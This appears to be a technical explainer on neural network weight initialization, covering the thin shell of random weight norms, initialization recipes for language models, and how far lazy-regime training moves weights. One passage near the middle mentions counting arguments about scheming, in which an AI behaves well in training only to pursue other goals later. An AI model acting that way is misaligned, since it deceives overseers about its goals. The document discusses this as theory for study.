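# The thin shell of random initial network weights and how far training moves them

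## What does it mean to treat trained weights as a random draw?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training software fills the list with random numbers, then changes them little by little until the network does its job, such as reading handwritten digits or continuing a sentence. In a large network, an enormous number of different settings of the weights would do the job equally well. Several theories of deep learning, and some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, treat the finished network as a random draw from these settings. Whether this is justified depends partly on what "random draw" means and partly on where the weights start and end up.

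### Weights, loss and training

Listing a network's N weights one after another gives a weight vector, which is a point in N-dimensional space. N is 3 in the small example below and many billions in large language models.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. At any point in weight space, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples. Engineers hope the trained network will generalize, meaning that it will also do well on examples that were absent from training. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), a large network has countless weight settings with zero training loss, only some of which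 generalize, yet SGD routinely finds ones that do, for reasons that remain unclear.

Most networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, often the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of units in a layer is its width, n.

Networks start from random weights because they can't learn properly from constant ones. In a ReLU network with every weight at zero, the hidden layers output zero and receive no gradient, so they never start learning. With any other constant, all the units in a layer compute the same output, receive the same gradient and take the same step throughout training, so a layer of 256 units can compute no more than a single unit could. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, demonstrates this with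 a layer of 16 units. The gradients of any two units differ by 0.00 with constant weights, while the largest difference with random weights of the same scale is 0.16 in one run.

The scale of the random numbers also matters. In a stack of ReLU layers of width 256, each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by about half the width times the variance of the weights. A standard deviation of 0.01 makes that factor 0.0128, and the signal nearly vanishes after ten layers; the textbook's ten-layer classifier was still no more accurate than chance after ten passes through the data. A standard deviation of 1 makes the factor 128, and the signal explodes. He initialization, designed for ReLU layers, brings the factor to 1 by setting the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. At width 256, the standard deviation is then about 0.09. Xavier initialization, a similar method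 for other kinds of unit, sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. With either method, engineers draw the weights independently from a Gaussian (the bell curve) or from a uniform distribution over a short interval, and wider layers get smaller weights. The resulting probability distribution over whole weight vectors is called the initialization distribution.

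### What "random" has to mean

Picking a random point in weight space requires a probability distribution, and that distribution cannot make all points equally likely. Weights can in principle take any value, and no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space. If we divide the space into boxes of side 1, there are infinitely many boxes, and a uniform distribution would give each the same probability. The probabilities would then add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity otherwise, but they must add up to exactly 1. Bruno de Finetti made the same observation about a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* recounts, cannot satisfy all of the standard axioms of probability. His solution was to give up the axiom for adding the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes.

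Comparing the volumes that different kinds of solution take up, without using probabilities, also fails, at least for ReLU networks. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, leaving aside the useless case where a whole layer of weights is zero. The proof relies on the fact that multiplying all the first-layer weights by a positive number α and dividing all the second-layer weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, this rescaling changes the volume of a small box of good weight vectors, and a suitable α makes the box as large as one likes. If the numbers are equal, the box keeps its volume, but repeated rescaling can produce endless copies that do not overlap.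 The total volume is infinite in both cases, for good and bad solutions alike, so comparing volumes cannot show which kind takes up more room.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) encountered infinite volumes in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. One of their data sets contains small images of digits, and some pixels are never used in the images they tested on. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the measured behaviour, so the region extends infinitely in those directions.

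The usual solution is to measure a region of weight space by its initialization measure, which is the probability that a fresh draw from the initialization distribution falls inside it. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the infinities disappear. The rescaled copies in the argument of Dinh and colleagues still exist, but the distant ones have almost no probability. This measure is also arguably more relevant than the volume within an arbitrary large box, because training starts from such a draw. Using it is still a choice, though, since engineers picked the distribution to keep signals from vanishing or exploding, not to express how likely one trained network is compared with another.

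### Three claims about a trained network

A network with three weights is enough to show how differently people can mean "random draw". It takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if xa + yb + z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Its weight vector is (x, y, z). Suppose each weight is initialized uniformly at random between −1 and 1. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a blog post that explains some of the research in this area, calculated the probabilities of certain functions. The function that always outputs 1 has probability 13/48, OR (1 if either input is 1) has 2/48, and AND (1 only if both are) has 1/48. Flipping the sign of every weight flips every output, so the function that always outputs 0 also has probability 13/48.

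Suppose we train this network on three of the four possible inputs, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), with 0 as the right answer for each. Only two functions fit this data, "always 0" and AND, and they differ only on the input left out, (1,1).

No serious argument needs the crudest claim, that the trained network resembles an unconditional draw (a fresh sample from the initialization distribution). If that were true, we would expect the network to get the training data wrong most of the time, since 34 of every 48 draws do.

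A more sensible claim is that the trained weights resemble a draw conditioned on low loss. Here one throws away every draw that fails to fit the data and keeps the rest, which are draws from the low-loss set: all weight vectors that fit the training data to a stated tolerance. In the example the kept draws make up 14/48 of the total. "Always 0" accounts for 13 in 14 of them and AND for 1 in 14. (These shares depend on the initialization distribution. With Gaussian weights of equal variance the kept draws still make up 14/48, but AND's share of them drops to about 1 in 20.)

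A weaker claim, about behaviour only, is that training produces each kind of behaviour about as often as conditioned draws would. If so, training the little network many times from different random starts should give "always 0" in roughly 13 runs out of 14. The frequencies could match even if the trained weights were much larger than any the initialization distribution could produce.

Long training by gradient descent does not match the conditioned draws, even in this tiny case. With the standard logistic loss for yes-or-no answers, every step lowers x, y and z, because a lower sum fits all three examples better. Given enough steps, x + y + z falls below zero wherever the run began, so all 14 runs out of 14 end with a network that answers 0 to everything. The conditioned draws put that outcome at 13 in 14, which is a good estimate of the typical result, but they also gave a 7 percent risk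 of AND when the real risk was zero. The trained weights do not look like kept draws either, because z ends up far below −1. If training instead stops as soon as the network fits the data, some runs end at AND, if only because a run that starts there already fits the data. So whether the claim about behaviour holds can depend on details of training that the conditioned draw leaves out.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) expresses these distinctions in symbols. P(f) is the probability that an unconditional draw computes the function f. If f does not fit the training data S, its conditional probability is zero. If it does, its conditional probability is P(f) divided by P(S), the total probability of all functions that fit. In the example, this is 13/48 divided by 14/48. Statisticians call P(f) the prior and the conditional probability the posterior. Mingard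 and colleagues compare the posterior with the probability that an optimizer such as SGD, started at random, ends at f. They estimated the optimizer's probability by training between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counting how many ended at f. They define a function as a network's answers on a fixed set of test inputs, so two networks with very different weights count as the same if their answers agree. Their main question, how similar the optimizer's probabilities are to the posterior, concerns only behaviour. They also report earlier work in which reasonable changes to the initialization distribution made little difference to P(f), at least for ReLU networks.

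Scherlis and Belrose discuss a stronger version, in which training samples weight vectors from the posterior itself, but they think it is probably false for real networks. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of training ending somewhere in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's initialization measure, whatever happens inside the region. Counting arguments about scheming infer that an AI may be behaving well in training only to pursue other goals later, because most candidates that fit the data would do so. These arguments also need a premise about draws conditioned on fitting the data, or about the frequency of behaviours. The fact that a fresh random draw would never turn out to be a working language model is not an objection to any of these views, because they already exclude draws that don't fit the data.

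### Guess and check, and the volume hypothesis

A literal way to take a conditioned draw is to guess and check, drawing weight vectors at random until one falls in the low-loss set. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried this on neural networks in place of gradient descent, guessing uniformly at random until a network got every training example right.

The procedure selects each part of the low-loss set with the correct conditional probability. Let p be the initialization measure of the low-loss set, and let q be the measure of some part of it, such as the part where the network computes AND. The procedure stops at guess k, inside that part, with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × q. Summing over all k gives q/p, which is the conditional probability of that part given low loss. The average number of guesses is 1/p, which is between three and four for the three-weight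 network.

Guessing weights at random quickly becomes impractical for larger problems. If all labellings of 32 examples into two classes were equally likely, a guess would succeed about once in four billion tries. Actual networks do better when the labels follow a simple pattern, because random weights favour simple functions, but Pakman and colleagues call the method unfeasible for bigger training sets or more classes. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they also explain why the number of guesses matters for generalization. If a guess fits the training set with probability p, a procedure that stops after 1/p guesses has tried at most about 1/p different hypotheses. By a classical result of learning theory, the number of examples needed to trust the hypothesis that fits grows with the logarithm of the number tried. A fit found after a few guesses is therefore probably not a fluke, but one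 found after a vast number may well be, unless the training set is large.

The volume hypothesis is the claim that networks generalize mainly because well-generalizing solutions fill most of the low-loss set, and training picks from that set roughly in proportion to volume. ("Volume" here may mean ordinary volume in a bounded space or, more often, initialization measure.) The hypothesis combines a claim about the network's architecture with a claim about training, and either could be false on its own. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives a version that concerns only the architecture, in which networks would still generalize if guess and check replaced gradient descent. Even if this is true, it does not follow that gradient descent picks solutions in the same proportions as guess and check does.

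Volumes can differ enough to matter. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that in a network with N weights, a minimum twice as flat as another along every weight takes up 2^N times as much volume. For a thousand weights, that is a factor of about 10^301. But many small regions can together have more volume than a single large one, so most of the volume need not lie in the flattest minimum.

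Pakman and colleagues object more fundamentally that the hypothesis, as a foundational explanation, is either tautological or ill-defined. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the right answers outside the training data. In the three-weight example, "always 0" fills 13/14 of the low-loss set, but it generalizes well only if the right answer for (1,1) is 0. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, and to explain the large volume of good solutions by that bias and the fact that right answers are often simple. That order of explanation seems better, though experiments that compare SGD with random sampling on a fixed task can go ahead under either description.

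How far a network moves in training, how probable its final region was beforehand, and what it has learned to do are separate matters, as a network with three weights shows. At (0.5, 0.45, −0.96) the network always outputs 0. Raising z by 0.02 makes it compute AND, so a tiny step moves it from a region with probability 13/48 to one with probability 1/48. Multiplying all three weights by 100 instead moves it much farther without changing any of its outputs. For networks of realistic size, we therefore need to find out where random draws lie in weight space, how far training moves a network from its starting point, and how probable the region where it stops was under the initial distribution.

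## Why do random initial weights all have almost the same length?

The length of a weight vector is its distance from the origin, the point where every weight is zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length is the sum of the squares of all N weights. This sum varies a lot between draws when there are three weights, but very little relative to its size when there are a million, because some weights are large, others are small, and the differences almost cancel. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a narrow range of distances from the origin, called the thin shell.

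### The average length and its spread

Suppose each of the N weights is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. The square of a weight has mean s². Since the mean fourth power of a weight is 3s⁴, the variance of its square is 3s⁴ − (s²)² = 2s⁴. The squared length is the sum of the N squares. Means add, and so do the variances of independent quantities, so the squared length has mean Ns² and variance 2Ns⁴. Its standard deviation is s²√(2N), which is a fraction √(2/N) of the mean.

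Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the length has a relative spread of 1/√(2N). Multiplying that by the typical length, s√N, gives an absolute spread of s/√2, or about 0.71s, which doesn't depend on N. Adding weights makes the squared length vary more, but it also makes the vector longer, and the same change in squared length has less effect on the length of a longer vector.

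*Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) proves, without the square-root approximation, that for s = 1 the mean length differs from √N by at most 1/√N and the variance of the length never exceeds 2. For large N, the calculation above predicts a variance of 0.5. Wegner also simulated 100 draws at each of several dimensions.

| N | √N | Average length | Variance of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
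| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.10 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.03 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 1000 | 1000.03 | 0.44 |

With a million weights and s = 1, the typical length is 1000 and the spread is 0.71, so about 95 percent of draws have lengths between 998.6 and 1001.4.

A more realistic case is a single weight matrix with 4096 inputs, 4096 outputs and s = 0.02. The GPT-2 language model's initialization recipe uses this value of s, and *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) treats that recipe as the standard baseline. The matrix has 4096² weights, about 16.8 million, so its length as one long vector (its Frobenius norm) is 4096 × 0.02 = 81.92, with a spread of 0.014. Multiplying every weight by 1.001 would increase the length by 0.08, almost six times the spread.

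Large deviations are much rarer than the standard deviation alone would guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, use a standard bound for Gaussian weights, which says that the squared length differs from its mean by a fraction t or more with probability at most 2exp(−Nt²/8), for any t between 0 and 1. With a million weights and s = 1, the probability that the length falls outside the range from 995 to 1005 (t = 0.01) is at most 7.5 in a million, and the probability that it falls outside the range from 949 to 1049 (t = 0.1) is below 10⁻⁵⁴². The true probabilities are even smaller. For t = 0.01, the deviation is about seven standard deviations, which has a true probability of roughly one or two in a trillion.

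Wegner proves a similar bound for the length itself. With s = 1, the probability that the length differs from √N by ε or more is at most 2exp(−ε²/16), for ε up to √N. This bound does not depend on N, so in any dimension from 100 up, at least 99.6 percent of draws have a length within 10 of √N. The result is weak in 100 dimensions, where 10 is the whole radius, but in a billion dimensions the radius is about 31,600, so a margin of 10 is a very thin layer.

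### Why almost no draw lands near the origin

Random draws of the weight vector almost never land near zero, even though the Gaussian they come from has its highest density there and no other neighbourhood of the same size is more probable. Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan warn in *Foundations of Data Science* that intuition from two or three dimensions can be far off in high dimensions, and this is a good example.

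A biased coin shows the same effect. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1000 flips is all heads. Nobody ever sees it, because it is only one sequence, while an enormous number of sequences have about 600 heads. Each of those is less probable, but together they have almost all of the probability.

For weights, volume takes the place of the number of sequences. The probability density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/(2s²)), which falls as r grows. But the volume of a thin layer at distance r is proportional to r^(N−1), just as the circumference of a circle grows with r and the surface area of a sphere with r². In high dimensions this growth is so fast that shrinking the radius of a ball by 1 percent removes 63 percent of its volume when N is 100 and 99.996 percent when N is 1000.

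The probability of landing at distance r is proportional to the product of the two, r^(N−1) × exp(−r²/(2s²)). This product peaks at r = s√(N−1), which is almost s√N for large N. Near the peak, it is close to a bell curve with standard deviation s/√2, the same spread as before.

With a million weights and s = 1, the density at distance 500 is about 10^162,860 times the density at distance 1000. But a layer at distance 500 has only about 10^−301,030 times the volume of an equally thick layer at 1000. The difference in volume outweighs the difference in density, so a length near 500 is less probable than one near 1000 by a factor of about 10^138,170.

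A random draw is unlikely to land near any fixed point, not just the origin. An exercise in Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability*, a standard textbook, bounds the probability of landing in a ball around such a point. For Gaussian weights, a ball whose radius is a fraction ε of the shell's radius, s√N, has a probability of at most (1.65ε)^N. If ε is one half and N is a million, that is less than 10^−83,000, even when the ball is centred on a point in the shell.

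### How far apart two draws are

In high dimensions, two random draws of nearly the same length are almost always far apart, because they are nearly perpendicular. Their inner product, the sum of the products of matching weights, has mean zero because positive and negative products are equally likely, and its standard deviation is s²√N. Dividing the inner product by the product of the two lengths, which is about Ns², gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√N in magnitude. For a million weights, that is around 0.001, which puts the angle typically within a tenth of a degree of 90.

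Two perpendicular vectors of length s√N have end points √2 × s√N apart, by Pythagoras' theorem. With a million weights and s = 1, two draws are about 1414 apart, with a spread of 1. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix with s = 0.02, the distance is 115.9 and the spread is 0.02. In Wegner's simulation with 100,000 dimensions, the average distance between pairs of draws was 447.35, compared with 447.21 for √2 times the radius.

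Even among many random starts, every pair is very likely to be almost perpendicular. Vershynin's bound for random directions implies that, with a million weights, the cosine between two Gaussian draws is larger than 0.01 in size with a probability below 10⁻²¹. A million separate starts make about 500 billion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has a cosine that large is still less than one in a billion. Vershynin also shows that the number of almost perpendicular vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension N, although at most N can be exactly perpendicular.

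A draw is also nearly perpendicular to any direction that does not depend on it, such as the direction from the origin to the final weights of some other training run. Its component along that direction is Gaussian with standard deviation s, so a vector of length 1000 typically extends only about 1 unit along it. Amari (2020) describes this geometrically in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*. The random output weights of a very wide network are spread evenly over a sphere, with tiny deviations in the radial direction, and their projection onto a few fixed dimensions shrinks to a small cloud around the origin. Amari uses this to argue that a solution to the training problem lies close to almost any random start.

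The length of a Gaussian draw is independent of its direction. Knowing that an initial weight vector has length 1000.3 fixes only one of the million numbers needed to specify it and leaves every direction as likely as before, so we learn almost nothing about which network was drawn from knowing that its weights lie in the thin shell.

### One shell for each matrix

Real networks rarely use the same s for every weight, because Xavier and He initialization set it according to the size of each matrix. He initialization uses a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs. A matrix has as many weights as its inputs times its outputs, so the number of inputs cancels and the matrix's length is close to √(2 × outputs). A square matrix of width n has a length close to √n under Xavier initialization.

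A network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small digit image), two hidden layers of width 1000 and a single output has three weight matrices. Under Xavier initialization, their lengths are about 29.6, 31.6 and 1.41. All the weights together have a length of about 43.4, which also varies little. Spokoiny (2023), in *Concentration of the squared norm of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector*, quotes a bound by Laurent and Massart for Gaussian vectors whose coordinates may have different variances. For this network, the bound gives a probability of at most 1 in 22,000 that the squared length exceeds its mean of 1881 by 9 or more, and the same limit for falling short by that much.

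But a single shell for the whole vector leaves out most of what we know about a draw. A weight vector whose three matrices have lengths 27, 27.4 and 20 also has a total length of about 43.4, so it lies on the big shell. But no one will ever draw it, because the weights in its last matrix would be about 14 times their usual size. Actual draws lie close to the much smaller set of vectors in which every matrix has its own typical length. This set is called a product of spheres, one for each matrix.

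The argument applies to any large group of weights chosen before looking at the draw, and matrices are just a convenient grouping. For example, the 4096 incoming weights of one unit in the matrix with s = 0.02 have a length of 1.28, with a spread of 0.014. Smaller groups have thicker shells relative to their radius. The spread is 1.1 percent of the length for these 4096 weights, but 0.017 percent for the whole matrix.

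The radii also depend on the network's width, n. Nagarajan and Kolter show that under Xavier initialization the Frobenius norm of each hidden matrix grows like √n, while its spectral norm (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) stays roughly constant. Random starts in wider networks are therefore farther from the origin and from one another, even though their effect on a signal stays about the same size. They conclude that a trained network's distance from the origin is a poor measure of its complexity. They prove that even for an untrained network the product of the squared Frobenius norms grows rapidly with width, although the gap between its training error and its error on new data does not.

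### Current recipes

Large language models are usually transformers, in which each block adds its update to a running total called the residual stream. Engineers often give the matrices that write into this stream smaller initial weights. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI's code for GPT-2 uses s = 0.02 for most weights but divides the weights of the residual layers by the square root of the number of those layers. With 64 such layers, a 4096 by 4096 matrix that writes into the stream would have length 10.24 instead of 81.92.

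*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) justifies such a correction by noting that the updates from different layers start out uncorrelated, so their variances add. Dividing each of 64 writing matrices by 8 therefore keeps the total variance about the same as the network gets deeper.

Other recipes differ mainly in how s depends on width. The models in *ArchSpace* (2026) use s = √(2/(5d)), where d is the width of the residual stream. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with s = 0.5/√d, which gives about 0.006 at a width of 7168, the value for DeepSeek-V3. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps s = 0.02 as the default for all layers instead of scaling it with width.

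Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, set s to the number of inputs raised to the power −γ. The usual choice is γ = 1/2, but they argue for γ = 1, which gives a square matrix of any width a length of only 1. (Whether a smaller radius helps a network learn is a separate matter.)

The documentation of *torch.nn.init* (2019), part of the widely used PyTorch library for training networks, lists the Xavier and He formulas. But if the user doesn't choose a method, PyTorch fills an ordinary layer with uniform draws between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs.

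The resulting radii for one square matrix of width 4096, without any reduction for residual layers, vary by a factor of 90:

| Recipe | s | Length of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| He | 0.0221 | 90.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0200 | 81.9 |
| Xavier | 0.0156 | 64.0 |
| *ArchSpace* | 0.0099 | 39.9 |
| PyTorch default | 0.0090 | 37.0 |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 0.0078 | 31.6 |
| Hang and colleagues, γ = 1 | 0.0002 | 1.0 |

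The lengths for *ArchSpace* and Trinity are 1.3 percent less than 4096 times s because both recipes redraw any weight more than three standard deviations from the mean, which affects only about 1 weight in 370. PyTorch's function for truncated draws puts its default cutoffs at −2 and 2 regardless of s. With s = 0.02, they are 100 standard deviations out, so the truncation has no effect.

### Weights that are not independent Gaussian draws

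Weights drawn from many distributions besides the Gaussian also lie in a thin shell. Vershynin proves that the length concentrates around s√N for any independent weights with mean square s², as long as extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian. Uniform and truncated draws meet this condition because they have no extreme values. The choice among these distributions changes only the shell's thickness. The spread in length is 0.45s for uniform weights and 0.71s for Gaussian weights, so the uniform version of Xavier initialization has a thinner shell than the Gaussian version, with the same radius. If each weight were s or −s with equal probability, every draw would have length exactly s√N, and the shell would have no thickness.

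If the weights are not drawn independently, the lengths may not cluster around a single radius. Suppose the software first tossed a coin to choose s = 0.01 or s = 0.03 and then used that value for the whole network. The lengths would cluster around two radii, one three times the other, however many weights there were. Standard initializers avoid this problem by fixing s beforehand and drawing each weight independently.

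Orthogonal initialization gives a square matrix the same length on every draw, even though its weights are not independent. The rows are random but perpendicular to each other, and each has length 1, so the squared length of the matrix equals the number of rows. At width 4096, the matrix has length 64, apart from rounding and an optional scaling factor.

Some parameters usually start at fixed values rather than random ones. GPT-2's biases, the numbers that its units add to their weighted sums, start at zero, though PyTorch's default layer draws its biases at random. Many networks also rescale the signal between layers and then multiply each coordinate by an adjustable number called a gain, which normally starts at one. In Trinity, a second set of gains starts at 1 divided by the square root of the number of layers.

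These constants add nothing to the spread of the length, but they can add a lot to the length. A transformer with 32 blocks of width 4096 and two sets of gains per block has 262,144 gains. If they all start at one, they contribute a length of 512, as much as 655 million ordinary weights with s = 0.02. The constants also complicate the initialization measure. Once training has changed a bias from 0 to 0.01, no fresh draw can reproduce that weight vector, and any region where the bias stays above zero has an initialization measure of zero. Comparing trained networks by this measure therefore requires leaving such parameters out or assigning them a spread that the real initialization does not have.

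## How far does training move a network in the lazy regime?

Two random draws of a million weights with s = 1 lie about 1414 apart, but fitting the training data may require moving the weights much less than that. In the lazy regime, the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the initial weights, so the distance the weights move follows from the geometry of linear regression with more weights than examples.

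### Linear regression with more weights than data

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has two weights, x and y, and its only training example has inputs (3, 4) and target 20. Every point on the line 3x + 4y = 20 fits the example. If the weights start at (1, −2), the output is −5, which is 25 too low. With squared loss, the gradient is the error times the inputs, so every step of gradient descent goes in the direction (3, 4), at right angles to the line. Training ends at (4, 2), a distance of 5 from the start. This is the closest point on the line to the start, because the shortest route from a point to a line meets it at a right angle.

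In a linear model with m training examples, the gradient is always a weighted sum of the m input vectors. These vectors are the rows of the data matrix, and their weighted sums form its row space, which has at most m dimensions. Gradient descent changes only the part of the weight vector that lies in this space. With a million weights and 100 examples, the weight vector therefore keeps its initial components in at least 999,900 perpendicular directions, however long training lasts. If no row is a weighted sum of the others and the steps are small enough, the error shrinks geometrically to zero, and the weights end at the solution nearest the start. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) uses this case as a model for more complicated ones.

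In the small example, the distance moved is the error divided by the length of the input vector, 25/5. Doubling the inputs would double the effect of each unit of movement on the output, so correcting the same error would take half the distance. The results on lazy networks rest on the same relation. If small changes to the weights have a large effect on the outputs, the network can fit its data without its weights moving far.

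### Why a wide random network has a solution nearby

Amari applies this geometry to a network with one hidden layer of n units. The hidden weights stay at their random values and training changes only the n output weights, so the model is a linear function of the hidden units' outputs. Each output weight starts as a Gaussian draw with variance 1/n, so the vector of output weights initially has a length of about 1.

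Let X be the matrix of hidden outputs, with a row for each of the m training examples and a column for each hidden unit, and let e be the vector of the initial network's errors. A change Δ to the output weights corrects all the errors if XΔ = e. The shortest such change is Δ = XᵀK⁻¹e, where K = XXᵀ. Gradient descent finds this change because its updates stay in the row space of X.

Each entry of K is computed by multiplying each hidden unit's outputs on two examples and adding up the products over all n units. The units are independent random draws, so by the law of large numbers the sum is close to n times a fixed average. K therefore grows in proportion to n, and its inverse shrinks like 1/n. So each output weight has to change by an amount of order 1/n, and by Pythagoras n changes of that size make a vector with length of order √n × 1/n = 1/√n.

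By the same formula, the squared distance is eᵀK⁻¹e, which is at most the squared length of e divided by nλ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K/n. This eigenvalue is close to zero if the hidden layer responds almost identically to two of the examples. With 100 examples, an error of 1 on each, λ = 0.1 and a million hidden units, the distance is at most 0.032, or about 3 percent of the initial length. Four million units would halve this bound.

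Amari's picture of a sphere projected onto a few dimensions leads to the same conclusion. The training data constrain only the m directions of the row space, and a random start typically extends only about 1/√n along each of them. With 100 examples and a million units, its component in the constrained directions has a length of about 0.01. The shortest solution is also within order 1/√n of the origin in these directions, because many tiny weights can together produce an output of ordinary size. Training therefore only has to move the weights a short distance in these m directions, and it can leave their random components in all the others unchanged. This holds for any bounded set of targets.

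The argument requires far more units (n) than training examples (m). Amari states that for large m each output weight may have to change by an amount of order m²/n, and that the theory stops holding once m exceeds the order of √n. Ignoring constants, the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in MNIST would require a layer of 3.6 billion units. The theory does not cover narrower networks, but they may still have solutions near their initial weights.

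Amari extends the argument to deep networks in which every layer learns. The derivatives of the output with respect to each weight replace the hidden outputs, and the distance is still of order 1/√n. A square hidden matrix starts with a length of about √n, so it moves even less relative to its initial length than the output weights do. But the extension assumes that the derivatives stay about the same during training, which needs a separate proof.

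### The neural tangent kernel

The derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, with one row for each training example and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the network's output on that example changes with that weight. The linear approximation of the network is its initial outputs plus J times the change in the weights. This approximation is linear in the weights but can still depend on the input data in complicated ways.

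The matrix K = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. With squared loss and very small steps, the vector of errors r changes at the rate −Kr. K generally changes as the weights move, but if it stays almost constant, the errors shrink as they would in linear regression, and the network becomes easy to analyse despite its complicated loss surface.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the linear approximation as a mathematical system to compare networks with, not as a design for a practical model. If a network's path stays close to that of its linear approximation, it converges in the same way. But if K has a zero eigenvalue at the start, some combinations of errors do not respond to any small change in the weights, so the linear approximation cannot fit arbitrary labels.

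### Bounds on the distance moved

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove bounds for a wide class of nonlinear models trained by gradient descent on squared loss. They call the Euclidean length of the vector of errors the misfit. The bounds depend on the singular values of J. For a step of length 1 in the row space of J, the linear approximation changes the outputs by at least σ_min, the smallest singular value, and at most σ_max, the largest.

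The theorem has two assumptions, which must hold everywhere within a distance of 4 × (initial misfit)/σ_min from the start:

- All singular values of the Jacobian stay between σ_min, which is positive, and σ_max.
- The Jacobians at any two points differ by at most σ_min²/(2σ_max) in spectral norm. (Alternatively, the Jacobian may change at any bounded rate, if the learning rate is small enough.)

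With a suitable learning rate, the misfit then shrinks geometrically to zero, and the weights stay within 4 × (initial misfit)/σ_min of their starting values. The same bound applies to the total length of the path, so gradient descent cannot take a long detour and come back. The proof shows that σ_min/4 times the distance from the start, plus the current misfit, never exceeds the initial misfit. Smaller learning rates and slightly different assumptions reduce the factor of 4 to almost 1.

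The distance also has a lower bound. The outputs change by at most σ_max per unit of distance, so every solution in the region is at least (initial misfit)/σ_max away. With an initial misfit of 10, σ_min = 5 and σ_max = 20, the trained network ends between 0.5 and 8 from where it started. In general, gradient descent moves at most 4σ_max/σ_min times as far as the nearest solution. If the two singular values are close, it moves at most about four times as far as necessary, but the guarantee means little if they differ by a factor of a thousand.

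Adding examples weakens the bound, because the initial misfit grows like √m and σ_min cannot rise. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a similar result for SGD, in which the weights probably stay within a larger multiple of (initial misfit)/σ_min.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem for networks covers one trained hidden layer of any width, but it allows no more training examples than the network has inputs. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the limit is 784 examples. They acknowledge a huge gap between this condition and practice, where having about as many weights as examples seems to be enough.

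They also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 500 or 5000 MNIST images with squared loss, 20 times each. At first, the distance each layer moved rose linearly as the misfit fell, as the theory predicts. The distance then began to level off, sooner with 5000 images than with 500. By the time the misfit had dropped to a fifth of its initial value, the output layer had moved by about 25 percent of its initial length with 500 images and 50 percent with 5000. A move of half the initial length isn't small, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which relates the distance moved to the distance to the nearest solution, not to the length of the initial weights.

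### Why the scale of the output matters

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that the scale of a model's output causes lazy training, and that almost any model can be made lazy, even one with a single weight. The number of weights had seemed a natural explanation because the first examples of lazy training were wide networks.

Their criterion compares how much the loss changes in a step with how much the Jacobian changes. For squared loss, training is lazy if

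κ = misfit × ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here ‖Dh‖ is the size of the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and ‖D²h‖ is the size of the second derivatives. To correct the errors, the weights must move a distance of roughly misfit/‖Dh‖. Over that distance, the first derivatives change by roughly ‖D²h‖ × misfit/‖Dh‖. Dividing by ‖Dh‖ gives κ, which is therefore the relative change in the first derivatives during training. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

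Suppose the initial output is zero and we multiply the output by a constant α. The misfit stays the same, but both kinds of derivative grow by a factor of α, so κ falls like 1/α. Chizat and colleagues prove that over any fixed training time (in suitably rescaled time), the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The final weights are within order 1/α² of those the linear approximation would reach, so for large α the two end points are much closer to each other than to the start.

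We can check this with a model that has one weight w and output α(w² − 1). Training starts at w = 1, where the output is zero, and the target output is 1.

| α | κ | Distance moved | Distance moved by the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.41421 | 0.50000 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00499 | 0.00500 |

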